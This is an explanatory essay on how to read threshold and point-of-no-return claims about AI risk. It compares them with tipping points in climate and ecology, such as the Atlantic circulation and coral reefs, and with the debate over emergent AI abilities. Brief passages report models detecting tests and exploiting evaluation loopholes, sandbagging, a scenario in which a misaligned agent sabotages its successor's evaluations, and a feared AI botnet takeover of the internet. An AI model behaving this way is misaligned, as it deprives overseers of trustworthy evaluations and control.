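# Thresholds, points of no return and falsifiability in AI risk claims

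## What a threshold claim asserts

A threshold claim is a statement that something changes at a certain line, on a scale or in time. Doctors make such claims about blood pressure, and engineers make them about the load on a bridge. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often make them too, saying that the danger begins at a certain level of ability or that after a certain moment it will be too late. The process behind these warnings is mostly gradual, as companies train somewhat larger models, the models complete somewhat longer tasks, and people hand over somewhat more of their work. Anyone who describes the risk as a line therefore needs to give a reason for drawing one, and what counts as a good reason depends on the kind of line they mean.

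One example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers launched on 22 September 2025, according to the OECD. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. The signatories write that governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Just before that, they cite experts who expect meaningful human control to become "increasingly difficult" in the coming years. They want an international agreement on "red lines", meaning prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI, by the end of 2026. Control could become more difficult without the window ever closing, and a reader can take the warning in five ways.

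### Five readings of one warning

Taken literally, the closing of the window is a **critical point**, a value at which the process starts to behave in a different way, whether or not anyone has drawn a line there. Cooling water from 20 °C to 10 °C only makes it colder, but cooling it past 0 °C normally turns it to ice. Temperature is the **control variable** here, the measured quantity on which the threshold sits. Applied to AI, this reading means that people who notice a mistake can still correct it below some level of AI ability, but not above it. Supporting this claim requires observations from both sides of the threshold, or from a close analogue, and an account of the mechanism that makes the two sides differ (in climate science, usually a feedback that amplifies itself). Nobody has observations of AI from beyond the threshold, so the claim depends mostly on the account of the mechanism.

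The words "increasingly difficult" suggest a **steep but smooth rise in harm**. Pharmacologists draw this as a dose-response curve, with the dose along the bottom and the share of people affected up the side. A standard form is

share affected = dⁿ / (dⁿ + kⁿ)

where d is the dose, k is the dose that affects half of all people, and n sets the steepness. To go from 10% affected to 90%, the dose must grow by a factor equal to the nth root of 81. With n = 1 that is an 81-fold increase, with n = 4 it is threefold, and with n = 8 it is only about 1.7-fold. On a chart that spans several powers of ten, the last of these curves looks like a cliff, though at no dose does anything change in kind. The evidence for this reading is a set of measurements at several doses, enough to fix the slope and the rough position of the steep part. A steep enough curve can justify urgent action without any critical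 point.

The red lines are **safety limits**, which people set to keep a process safe, usually short of the suspected danger. The organisers describe them as "limits, agreed upon internationally", and one of their examples is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems. A speed limit of 50 km/h is also a safety limit. Nothing special happens to a car at 51 km/h, and a fatal crash at 45 km/h does not make the limit false, because a limit can be well or badly placed but not true or false. Defending where it is placed requires evidence on how risk rises with speed, some allowance for error, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of faster traffic. Measurement cannot settle that judgement, and the same difficulty arises in the dispute over planetary boundaries, the limits that Earth scientists have proposed for human pressure on the planet. Much of the groundwork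 for setting such limits is still missing for AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the design of workable red lines for loss of control as a research task.

Governments could also treat the closing window as a **trigger**, a threshold that commits someone to a stated action when it is crossed. A smoke alarm sounds at a certain density of smoke, and the household gets out. The density matters only because the manufacturer has set it low enough to leave time for escape and high enough that toast does not set off the alarm. Choosing a trigger therefore requires evidence about false alarms, missed fires and warning time. A trigger also needs people who will respond to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments". In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds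 itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a credible pause in AI development must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

It matters in practice who judges whether a threshold has been met. In August 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, sets this announcement beside a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether a model met such a rating. If nobody else took over that work, the threshold remained in the framework but no one was checking whether models had met it.

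The end of 2026 is a **deadline**, a date announced for action. A tax authority can set a filing date if it has the power to do so and some reason for wanting the returns by then, even though the taxpayer's affairs are no different in kind the next day. Someone who presents a date as the last chance asserts much more. They claim that the date is based on a point of no return, the last moment at which a named set of actions can still avert a named outcome with a stated probability. Supporting that claim requires calculating how fast the danger grows and how long the actions take to work. The signed text contains no such calculation. If 31 December 2026 passes without an agreement, governments will have missed a target, but that alone won't show whether it is too late to avert the outcome.

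### Smooth processes and vivid lines

A continuous process can still have a threshold, though critics often cite continuity as an objection to threshold claims. At a critical point, a smooth change in the control variable can produce an abrupt change in the response. For example, water cooled from 1 °C to −1 °C passes through every temperature in between, yet it turns from liquid to ice. Safety limits and triggers are also compatible with continuity, because people may draw a line on a smooth curve wherever it is useful. Critics may still suspect that a series of steps can't make the difference if no single step does.

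That suspicion goes back to the heap paradox, or sorites, usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until it seems to follow that a million do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theorists think the argument has a defect, though they disagree about what it is. Some hold that one of the steps is false because there is a sharp boundary, but we cannot find out where it is. Others hold that "heap" has no definite application over a range of middle cases. On either view, a million grains make a heap and one grain does not. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington points to an everyday version, in which an unwelcome task can always just as well be done tomorrow, so it never gets done even though each day's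 delay is harmless.

So large differences can build up from steps that are each too small to matter. But neither the paradox nor a vivid phrase gives any reason to believe that one step is special. Most of the essay by Favaro and Clark is about trends. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; a year later it could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. They argue that the trend, if it continues far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. "We are not there yet," they add. Fortune (2026) reported this as a threshold that had not yet been crossed. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog quoted them as writing "We have not yet reached the point of no return".

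Favaro and Clark described a capability that did not yet exist and said that it might increase the risk of losing control. In one of their three possible futures, the trend stalls. The claim of irreversibility appeared only in the paraphrase, which gave no evidence for it.

Scientists have got carried away with the idea of sudden change at critical points before. In the 1970s catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of such change, spread from biology to economics, psychology and linguistics. It fell from favour as critics complained that its applications lacked justification and predictive power. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) fear that loose talk of tipping points could discredit the theory behind them in the same way.

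### Four terms from AI safety

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, analyse and increasingly to act on a computer by itself. A **capability evaluation** is a test of what such a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a simulated company network. Anyone who places a threshold on AI ability depends on these tests much as a speed limit depends on speedometers. (The main alternative as a control variable is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making the model, which is easier to measure and says less about what the model can do.)

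Tests of what models can do have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to reveal it, and a threshold is much less useful if nobody can tell which side of it a model is on.

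Bengio and colleagues define **misalignment** as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is separate from capability, so a weak model can be badly misaligned and do little damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that developers still have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals they intend.

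Definitions of **loss of control** differ on whether it has a threshold. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which makes crossing the threshold close to irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Reliability comes in degrees, so a model that obeys 999 out of 1,000 shutdown commands falls somewhere on a continuum rather than clearly on one side of a threshold.

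*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that it is not binary. People can lose control over minor matters and keep it over major ones, and one group can lose it while another does not. If this is right, "control", like "heap", has no sharp boundary, and anyone who warns that we will lose control at a certain threshold has to specify whose control, over what, and how much of it. A gradual loss could still include a point after which people cannot regain what they have given up, but that claim would need its own evidence.

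### Contradiction, probability and lag

A claim is **falsifiable** if some possible observation would contradict it. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* gives a simple version, in which the claim implies a checkable prediction and is false if that prediction fails. Karl Popper made falsifiability the criterion for a scientific theory. Calling a claim falsifiable does not imply that it is doubtful, since many falsifiable claims are true.

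Claims stated as probabilities are harder to contradict. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, an estimate that no single outcome can contradict. Suppose a sceptic says 1%. Survival is then 99% probable on the sceptic's view and 50% probable on Irving's, so if humanity survives, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of about two. Seeing a coin land heads once gives equally strong evidence that it is two-headed rather than fair. Extinction would favour Irving by fifty to one, but nobody would be left to record it. Forecasters can normally check a 50% estimate by making many of them and counting how often the events occur, but human extinction can happen only once, so any test has to use smaller predictions that follow from the same view.

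Hedged wording has a similar effect but is less precise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that period, March to September 2027, ends without such a botnet, he will not have been wrong, because he wrote about what a swarm could do and gave no probability. A trial on a simulated network might count against his claim, but only if he and his critics had agreed beforehand on what it should show.

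**Lag** is the time between crossing a threshold and the moment its consequences can be seen. Disease from asbestos commonly appears decades after exposure. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a speck of dust or a knock starts crystals forming, so a bottle of liquid water at −5 °C does not refute the textbook account of freezing. Börner and Dijkstra describe it as a common misunderstanding that crossing a threshold always coincides with a tipping event, which is a lasting and disproportionate change driven by self-amplifying feedback. The event can come much later, or not at all if the system returns across the threshold in time. It can also occur when the outside pressure never crossed a threshold.

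An AI might even lengthen the lag itself. In one scenario in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a misaligned agent doing research inside a company sabotages the evaluations of its successor, and the company starts using the successor without noticing that it is also misaligned. A lag can be the real reason nothing has happened yet, but anyone whose prediction has failed can also use it as an excuse. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the person making the prediction stated the length of the lag in advance.

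### Sorting a sentence

Four questions assign a threshold claim to one of the five readings. A sentence that contains two lines needs sorting twice.

1. Is the line itself a date by which someone should act? Then it is a deadline, and the thing to ask for is the calculation behind the date, if there is one. If it is not, go to question 2.
2. Would the line exist if nobody had drawn it? If people drew it, go to question 3. If it is supposed to lie in the process, go to question 4.
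3. Does crossing it commit a named party to a stated action? If so it is a trigger, and otherwise a safety limit.
4. Does the process behave differently in kind beyond the line, or does the same harm just get worse quickly? A difference in kind makes it a critical point. If the sentence leaves this open, treat it as a steep but smooth rise, which takes less evidence to support.

The investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks AI developers to stop "before it is too late and a model irretrievably takes control". He gives no date and refers to no limit that anyone set, and "irretrievably" describes a difference in kind, so he is asserting a critical point and needs to supply a mechanism and a control variable. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability". The word "critical" suggests a critical point, but his argument for slowing down works just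 as well if the danger rises steeply and smoothly, and the phrase alone does not commit him to more than that. Bengio and colleagues define a "risk threshold" as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when exceeded. This definition combines a safety limit with a trigger, and the two can fail separately. For example, a company may set a sensible limit but attach an ineffective action to it.

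## Testing for a critical point in climate and ecology

Climate scientists and ecologists have searched for critical points in oceans, ice sheets, forests and lakes for decades, and they still disagree about where such points exist. One reason is that nobody can rerun the Earth's history with less pressure on it and compare the results. Another is that a steep but smooth response, a delayed response and a real change in kind can look alike in a short record. It helps to begin with a system simple enough that its critical point can be derived from its equation.

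### A system with two resting states

Picture a ball that can rest in either of two valleys, with a ridge between them. Börner and Dijkstra use a model of this kind. One version of it, without random shocks, is

m dx/dt = −x[(x − 2)² + F − 1]

where x is the state of the system, F is the outside pressure on it (the control variable) and m is its inertia. The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero. As long as F is below 1 there are three such places: a lower valley at 0, an upper valley at 2 + √(1 − F), and the top of the ridge at 2 − √(1 − F), where the slightest nudge sends the system down one side or the other.

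| Pressure F | Upper valley | Ridge | Distance between them | Recovery rate in the upper valley (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 3.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.32 | 1.68 | 0.63 | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

At F = 1 the upper valley and the ridge meet and disappear, leaving only the lower valley. Mathematicians call this critical point a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. If the pressure rises slowly, x falls gradually from 3 to 2 and then drops to 0. Lowering F to 0 again does not bring the system back, because the lower valley is still there and the system stays in it.

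Random shocks can tip the system without any change in F, so two identical systems at the same F can end up in different valleys. At F = 0, a shock has to move the system by more than 2 to get it over the ridge, but at F = 0.9 a shock of 0.64 is enough.

The system can also tip because the pressure changes too fast. In another version of the model, the upper valley and the ridge both move as F rises. When F goes from 0 to 0.7, the upper valley moves from 3 to about 4.65 and the ridge from 1 to about 3.55, which is past the system's starting point. The system is safe if it keeps pace with its valley, but it tips if it lags so far behind that the ridge overtakes it. It kept up when Börner and Dijkstra raised F to 0.7 over 200 units of time, but tipped when they did so over 143 units. F never came near 1 in either run, so a threshold on the level of F would not have predicted the tipping.

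Inertia is one cause of the lag between crossing a critical point and any visible tipping. Suppose F in the first version jumps to 1.1 and stays there. The upper valley disappears, but the downward push near x = 2 is weak, so the system takes roughly 5 units of time to pass through that region if m = 1 and roughly 600 if m = 120. For most of that time, an observer would see only a slow drift. Börner and Dijkstra also simulated an overshoot in which F falls back soon enough for the system to return to the upper valley.

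### Looking for a tipping event in a record

Nobody knows the equation or the position of the ridge for a real ocean or forest. Börner and Dijkstra therefore test whether a tipping event happened during a given period, without first locating a critical point. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the quantity to watch, the pressure on it and the period to examine.
2. Fit a null model, which describes how the system would behave if its response stayed proportional to the pressure. The simplest is m dx/dt = −(x − x\*) + βF(t). In this model x moves towards a target, x\* + βF, with a delay set by m, and β is the sensitivity to the pressure.
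3. Measure the gap between the record and the null model. The gap has to stay small before the suspected transition, grow during it and remain large afterwards.
4. Refit the null model around a new resting state. It should now describe the period after the transition, which must last at least as long as the transition itself.
5. Identify an amplifying feedback that accounts for the size and speed of the departure.

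They tried this on simulations of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In a run with medium emissions, the circulation weakened and recovered, and a null model fitted to that run described it fairly well. The same null model failed on a run with high emissions, where the circulation ended up more than 5 sverdrups (5 million cubic metres of water per second) weaker than predicted and stayed there. A known feedback explained the difference. The AMOC carries salt north, where the dense, salty water sinks and keeps the current going. A weaker current brings less salt, so less water sinks and the current weakens further.

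The test works only in retrospect, because the new state has to last for a while before anyone can call it persistent. It also gives no result for a system that never settles into an approximately proportional response before or after the change.

Börner and Dijkstra's five steps do not require a change to be abrupt or irreversible, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes tipping as a reorganisation that is "often" abrupt and/or irreversible. Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on the timescale used for comparison. Ice sheets are losing mass quickly by the standards of glaciers, which change over thousands of years, but slowly compared with the rise in greenhouse gases. A sudden change may also be just a proportional response to a sudden change in pressure. Irreversibility is hard to check because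 someone would have to reverse the pressure and observe the result. Even that can mislead, since a system with no critical point will fail to retrace its path if it has inertia and the pressure reverses quickly. Other researchers still hold that any tipping transition should be hard to reverse.

An amplifying feedback is not enough to prove a critical point, because stabilising processes may outweigh it. Arctic summer sea ice is an example. Tim Lenton and colleagues put it on their influential list of tipping candidates in 2008, and *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) still included it. Bright ice reflects sunlight, while dark water absorbs it and melts more ice. But open water loses heat quickly in winter and thin ice thickens faster than thick ice, so when modellers remove all the summer ice from a simulation, it grows back within a few years. David Armstrong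 McKay and colleagues dropped summer sea ice from their revised list in 2022. Börner and Dijkstra allow reversible tipping, so reversibility alone would not rule it out for them. However, the September ice area has shrunk roughly in proportion to humanity's total carbon dioxide emissions, and a proportional response is what their null model describes.

Börner and Dijkstra received two referee reports in 2026. One referee called the paper "absolutely excellent" and had almost nothing to add. The other liked the definition but questioned the test. When carbon dioxide rose very slowly in the simulations, the test with the first null model indicated a tipping event even though the circulation had stayed strong. Börner and Dijkstra then chose a null model with slower oscillations, which gave the right answer. The referee pointed out that they had needed to know the answer to choose the model,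 and asked whether the test could classify a case nobody had already classified. The same referee found the persistence rule arbitrary, since five or ten quiet years after a transition of the same length would prove little, and asked how anyone would demonstrate the feedback in a real system, where the landscape of valleys and ridges is unknown.

The objection about the null model is the most damaging, because a sufficiently flexible null model can absorb almost any record and a rigid one will raise false alarms. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the null model on one set of data and applying it unchanged to another, as Börner and Dijkstra did with the medium and high emissions runs. The real Atlantic offers no second run. (The journal has since published a revised version of the paper.)

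### Thousands of field results and hardly any thresholds

Ecologists can fertilise one plot of land and leave the next one alone, a kind of comparison climate scientists can't make. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues used thousands of such comparisons to test whether ecosystems generally respond to human pressure with a threshold. They found 979 candidate meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier studies, and kept 24 after exclusions. They divided these into 36 cases with 4,601 measured effects, leaving out laboratory experiments. Each effect was a difference between a disturbed site and a control, for example in the amount of plant growth. The pressures included warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species.

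If many ecosystems have thresholds, rising pressure should push some sites past theirs before others, so the responses should spread out and perhaps fall into two separate clusters. In 23 of the 36 cases, the response changed with the strength of the pressure, but a gradual effect would produce that too. The spread changed significantly in eight cases, but in three of those it widened only at the very highest pressures, and in two it narrowed. The other three looked like a new type of response beyond a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes under fertiliser. None of the 36 cases showed separate clusters.

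Hillebrand and colleagues also checked whether their method could have found thresholds. They simulated data for nine situations, five of which contained a threshold, and added increasing amounts of random noise, with 1,000 datasets at each level. With no noise, the tests together mostly worked. With moderate noise, the test for clusters lost all its power. The test for spread also weakened quickly, unless every ecosystem had its threshold at the same place, which is unlikely. The paper is not quite consistent about how much noise the tests can tolerate. The main text says that only nearly ideal data reveal thresholds reliably, while the methods section reports high reliability as long as the noise is less than half the size of the signal.

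The strength of the null result as evidence against a threshold depends on that power. Suppose a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real threshold 90% of the time. A null result then has a probability of 95% if there is no threshold and 10% if there is one, so it is 9.5 times as likely without a threshold as with one. If the test detects a real threshold only 20% of the time, that ratio falls to about 1.2, and a null result provides almost no evidence about whether the threshold exists.

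Four sustainability researchers made a similar point in a published reply in 2021. They argued that pooling ecosystems with thresholds at different levels of pressure can hide all of those thresholds, and that researchers have documented abrupt, lasting shifts in many individual ecosystems. They added that managers benefit from knowing that a threshold may exist even if its position is uncertain. Hillebrand's team answered that they had never denied that thresholds exist, but that a list of positive cases can't show how common they are, because a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is much less likely to be published. They also worried that a focus on sudden shifts would lead people to overlook gradual damage that is just as harmful. In their data, even the smallest pressures were sometimes accompanied by more than fivefold changes.

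The study by Hillebrand and colleagues is weak evidence against a critical point in any particular lake or reef, but it is good evidence that a manager can't expect to locate one from pooled field data. It also weakens the presumption that ecosystems have thresholds unless someone shows otherwise. Few of the experiments lasted longer than some tens of generations, so a defender of thresholds could say that the shifts had not had time to appear. Hillebrand and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that if it is always available, the idea of a threshold can't be tested.

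### The Atlantic circulation

The idea that the AMOC might have two stable states is much older than the worry about global warming. The oceanographer Henry Stommel proposed it in 1961 with a very simple model, and later researchers found two states in far more complex ones. For several years the usual estimate put the threshold for a collapse at 4 °C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 °C to 8 °C. The lower end of that range is about today's level. In 2025 a team that included René van Westen of Utrecht University proposed about 2.5 °C instead, as Keating recounts in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*

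A year later, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra questioned whether the AMOC collapses at a fixed temperature in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026). They raised carbon dioxide at three speeds in the same climate model. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, the circulation began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. At 0.5 parts per million a year, it was still stable at 5.5 °C. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has actually risen by an average of 2.6 parts per million a year over the past decade. In the fast runs, the surface water became lighter more quickly than the water below it and stopped sinking. In the slow run, the deep ocean had time to adjust, extra evaporation left the Atlantic saltier, and the retreat of sea ice helped water keep sinking.

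This is the two-valley model's critical rate of change, now in a detailed simulation. But the result comes mainly from one climate model and depends on a correction. Climate models tend to make the AMOC too stable, so the team added 0.45 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic to compensate. Under a medium-emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv added but recovered with 0.18 Sv. When the modellers slowly increase fresh water alone, the same climate model has a critical point at about 0.5 Sv, roughly 65 times the present melt from Greenland. So a system can have a critical point on one control variable and no known critical point on another. Van Westen and colleagues avoid the term "tipping point" for their warming runs because they can't tell whether the circulation would eventually recover.

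Chance also affects whether and when a system tips. In a 2023 experiment, modellers ran the same scenario ten times with slightly different natural variability, and the AMOC collapsed for good in two runs. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) warns against reading this as a 20% risk, because there were only ten runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of ten is about 3% to 56%. Simpler models allow far more runs. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) describes 20,000 simulations with the same freshwater input but different random noise. Without noise, the model tipped at 0.53 Sv when the fresh water increased slowly. With noise, it tipped at 0.43 Sv on average, and under faster change some runs tipped while others did not. Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist at the Alfred Wegener Institute,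 prefers to speak of "critical ranges", according to Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*.

Some researchers have tried to date the collapse from historical records instead of models. They rely on the recovery rate in the last column of the table above, which falls towards zero as the system approaches its critical point. A system close to tipping should therefore take longer to recover from small disturbances, and its fluctuations should grow and last longer. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for these signs in North Atlantic sea surface temperatures and extrapolated to project a collapse between 2037 and 2109, most likely around mid-century.

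The date depends on several assumptions. The continuous record of the AMOC at 26.5° north began only in 2004 and earlier direct measurements are sparse, so researchers have to infer the circulation from sea temperatures for most of the historical period. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that such predictions assume a fold bifurcation lies ahead, which is disputed, and adds that simulated collapses might be temporary responses. If the danger comes from the speed of warming, slower recovery doesn't necessarily indicate any particular year. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues, in a rebuttal cited by *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026), concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data. The climate physicist Niklas Boers thinks the AMOC has become less stable, but told Keating that an early warning in the sense of a prediction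 "just doesn't work".

In June 2026, 61 specialists met to establish where they agreed about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms, and that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The participants disagreed about whether the AMOC has already weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming can push it past a tipping point. They also thought the evidence for total collapses in the distant past was weaker than it once seemed. Because fresh water and carbon dioxide weaken the circulation in different ways, the report recommends that modellers look for tipping mainly by raising carbon dioxide in their models.

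Published estimates of the risk of an AMOC collapse differ partly because they cover different periods. The IPCC has medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse before 2100, and a 2025 study of 34 climate models also found a collapse this century unlikely. Another 2025 study ran models beyond 2100 and found an eventual shutdown in 67% of runs with very high emissions and 25% of runs with low emissions. Van Westen explains that a simulated AMOC may still be at 12 Sv in 2100 although its collapse has already begun, and that the process can take a century. In April 2026, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf put the chance of a shutdown at "more than 50%", according to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*. His figure is consistent with the IPCC's statement if a shutdown would most likely come after 2100.

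### Have warm-water corals tipped?

In October 2025 the Global Tipping Points report, an international assessment that Lenton led, stated that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their tipping point. It put the threshold at 1.2 °C of global warming, with a range from 1 °C to 1.5 °C, and the world had warmed by about 1.4 °C. Some reef scientists accepted that reefs were in steep decline but objected that corals may adapt and that some reefs could survive 2 °C. On the report's own figures the statement is probable rather than certain, because warming had not reached the upper end of the range.

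The report says that a tipping point "occurs when" change becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold. Börner and Dijkstra criticise this wording because it conflates the threshold with the event of crossing it. The difference is important for corals. Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, turn white and often die. That is a direct response to heat, so mass deaths in a hot year do not by themselves show that the decline would continue without more heat. The best candidate for a feedback comes afterwards, when seaweed covers the dead reef and keeps young corals from settling.

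A single global threshold also has to cover thousands of reefs that differ in species, temperature and fishing. Suppose each reef has its own critical point somewhere between 1 °C and 2 °C of warming. The total area of living coral would then fall steeply but smoothly, with no threshold at any particular global temperature, even though every reef tipped. Pooling caused the same problem for Hillebrand and colleagues. Corals under warming were one of their three cases that looked like a threshold, but even there the responses did not form two clusters.

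The global claim is hard to confirm by Börner and Dijkstra's test for now, because marine heatwaves keep returning before reefs can stabilize in a new state. A tipping event is easier to test for on an individual reef that has several cooler years after a die-off and young corals nearby. If the reef regrows, that would count against a tipping event there. If seaweed remains dominant through those years and researchers can show that it stops the corals from settling, the case for a tipping event becomes much stronger.

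## Whether AI progress has critical points

AI developers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and test each one, so they are better placed than climate scientists to find a critical point, provided it lies at a level of ability that AI has already reached. Such experiments can directly test the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They help much less in testing the claims that AI research will keep speeding itself up once AI does it and that developers will have only one chance to make a sufficiently powerful AI safe.

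### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had abilities that smaller ones lacked, and called these abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example and describes how models do no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain scale, and then do far better. If abilities arrive this way, a slightly larger model could have a dangerous ability that smaller models showed no sign of.

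Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring produces many of these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the right answer to a question is 30 tokens long, and the model earns a point only if every token is correct. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p³⁰.

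| Accuracy per token | Chance of an exact 30-token answer | Length of answer it gets exactly right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 3 tokens |
| 0.90 | 4% | 7 tokens |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14 tokens |
| 0.99 | 74% | 69 tokens |

Accuracy per token rises gradually, while the score on exact answers goes from almost zero to about three quarters. Small tests exaggerate this apparent jump. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has an 88% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions that require exact answers, which would make it look as if it had no ability.

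A pass mark can make any smooth score appear to jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score z = a log s + b, where s is the size of the model. If examiners report only whether z exceeds a fixed mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular size, though nothing in the model changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and found mostly smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

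In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave two multiple-choice exams to models saved at different stages of training. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve markedly only when the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text, fell below a certain value. The last two measures are continuous, so a pass mark in the scoring can't explain why they improved only past that point. The result also defines the threshold by the model's loss instead of its size.

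*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the way Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the index of emergence is the total gain (85 points) divided by the median step (10 points), or 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent under Schaeffer and colleagues' rule, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also finds discontinuities on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, that remain when the metric is changed.

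The dispute was still unsettled in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the errors on single examples and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. They still can't say in general which changes in behaviour come from changes in a model's internal mechanisms. A transition during training is also different from a transition between model sizes, because it might happen at some stage of training in every model, large or small.

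The model size at which an ability appears depends on how hard people try to bring it out. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could bring out abilities that smaller models already had but did not show. Anyone who reports that an ability appears at a certain size should therefore state the prompting and training used. A safety limit set just below that size may be too high, because smaller models could show the ability with different prompting or training.

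A jump in exact answers can still matter, since a program that is 95% correct may not run. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in January that two models released the previous November had improved only incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", opening up much harder coding problems. The 2023 argument is about prediction. The jump surprises people who track only exact answers, but they could see it coming by tracking accuracy per token. For most tasks, the evidence supports a steep but smooth rise, which can itself be dangerous.

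### The time-horizon trend

The last column of the table is a small-scale version of the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated how long a task a model could complete half the time. In the table, a rise in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the error rate to a fifth and makes the horizon five times longer. If a model steadily makes fewer mistakes per hour of work, its horizon will likewise grow exponentially, without any new ability appearing suddenly.

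*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. But an exponential curve has no critical point. Its doubling time is constant, and the place where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the chart.

A shorter doubling time would be a better sign that something has changed, and the doubling time has shortened. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and computers can check answers in them automatically, which makes it easy to train models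 by trial and error. So the acceleration may come from a new training method applied where it works best, and it may not extend to everything else a model does.

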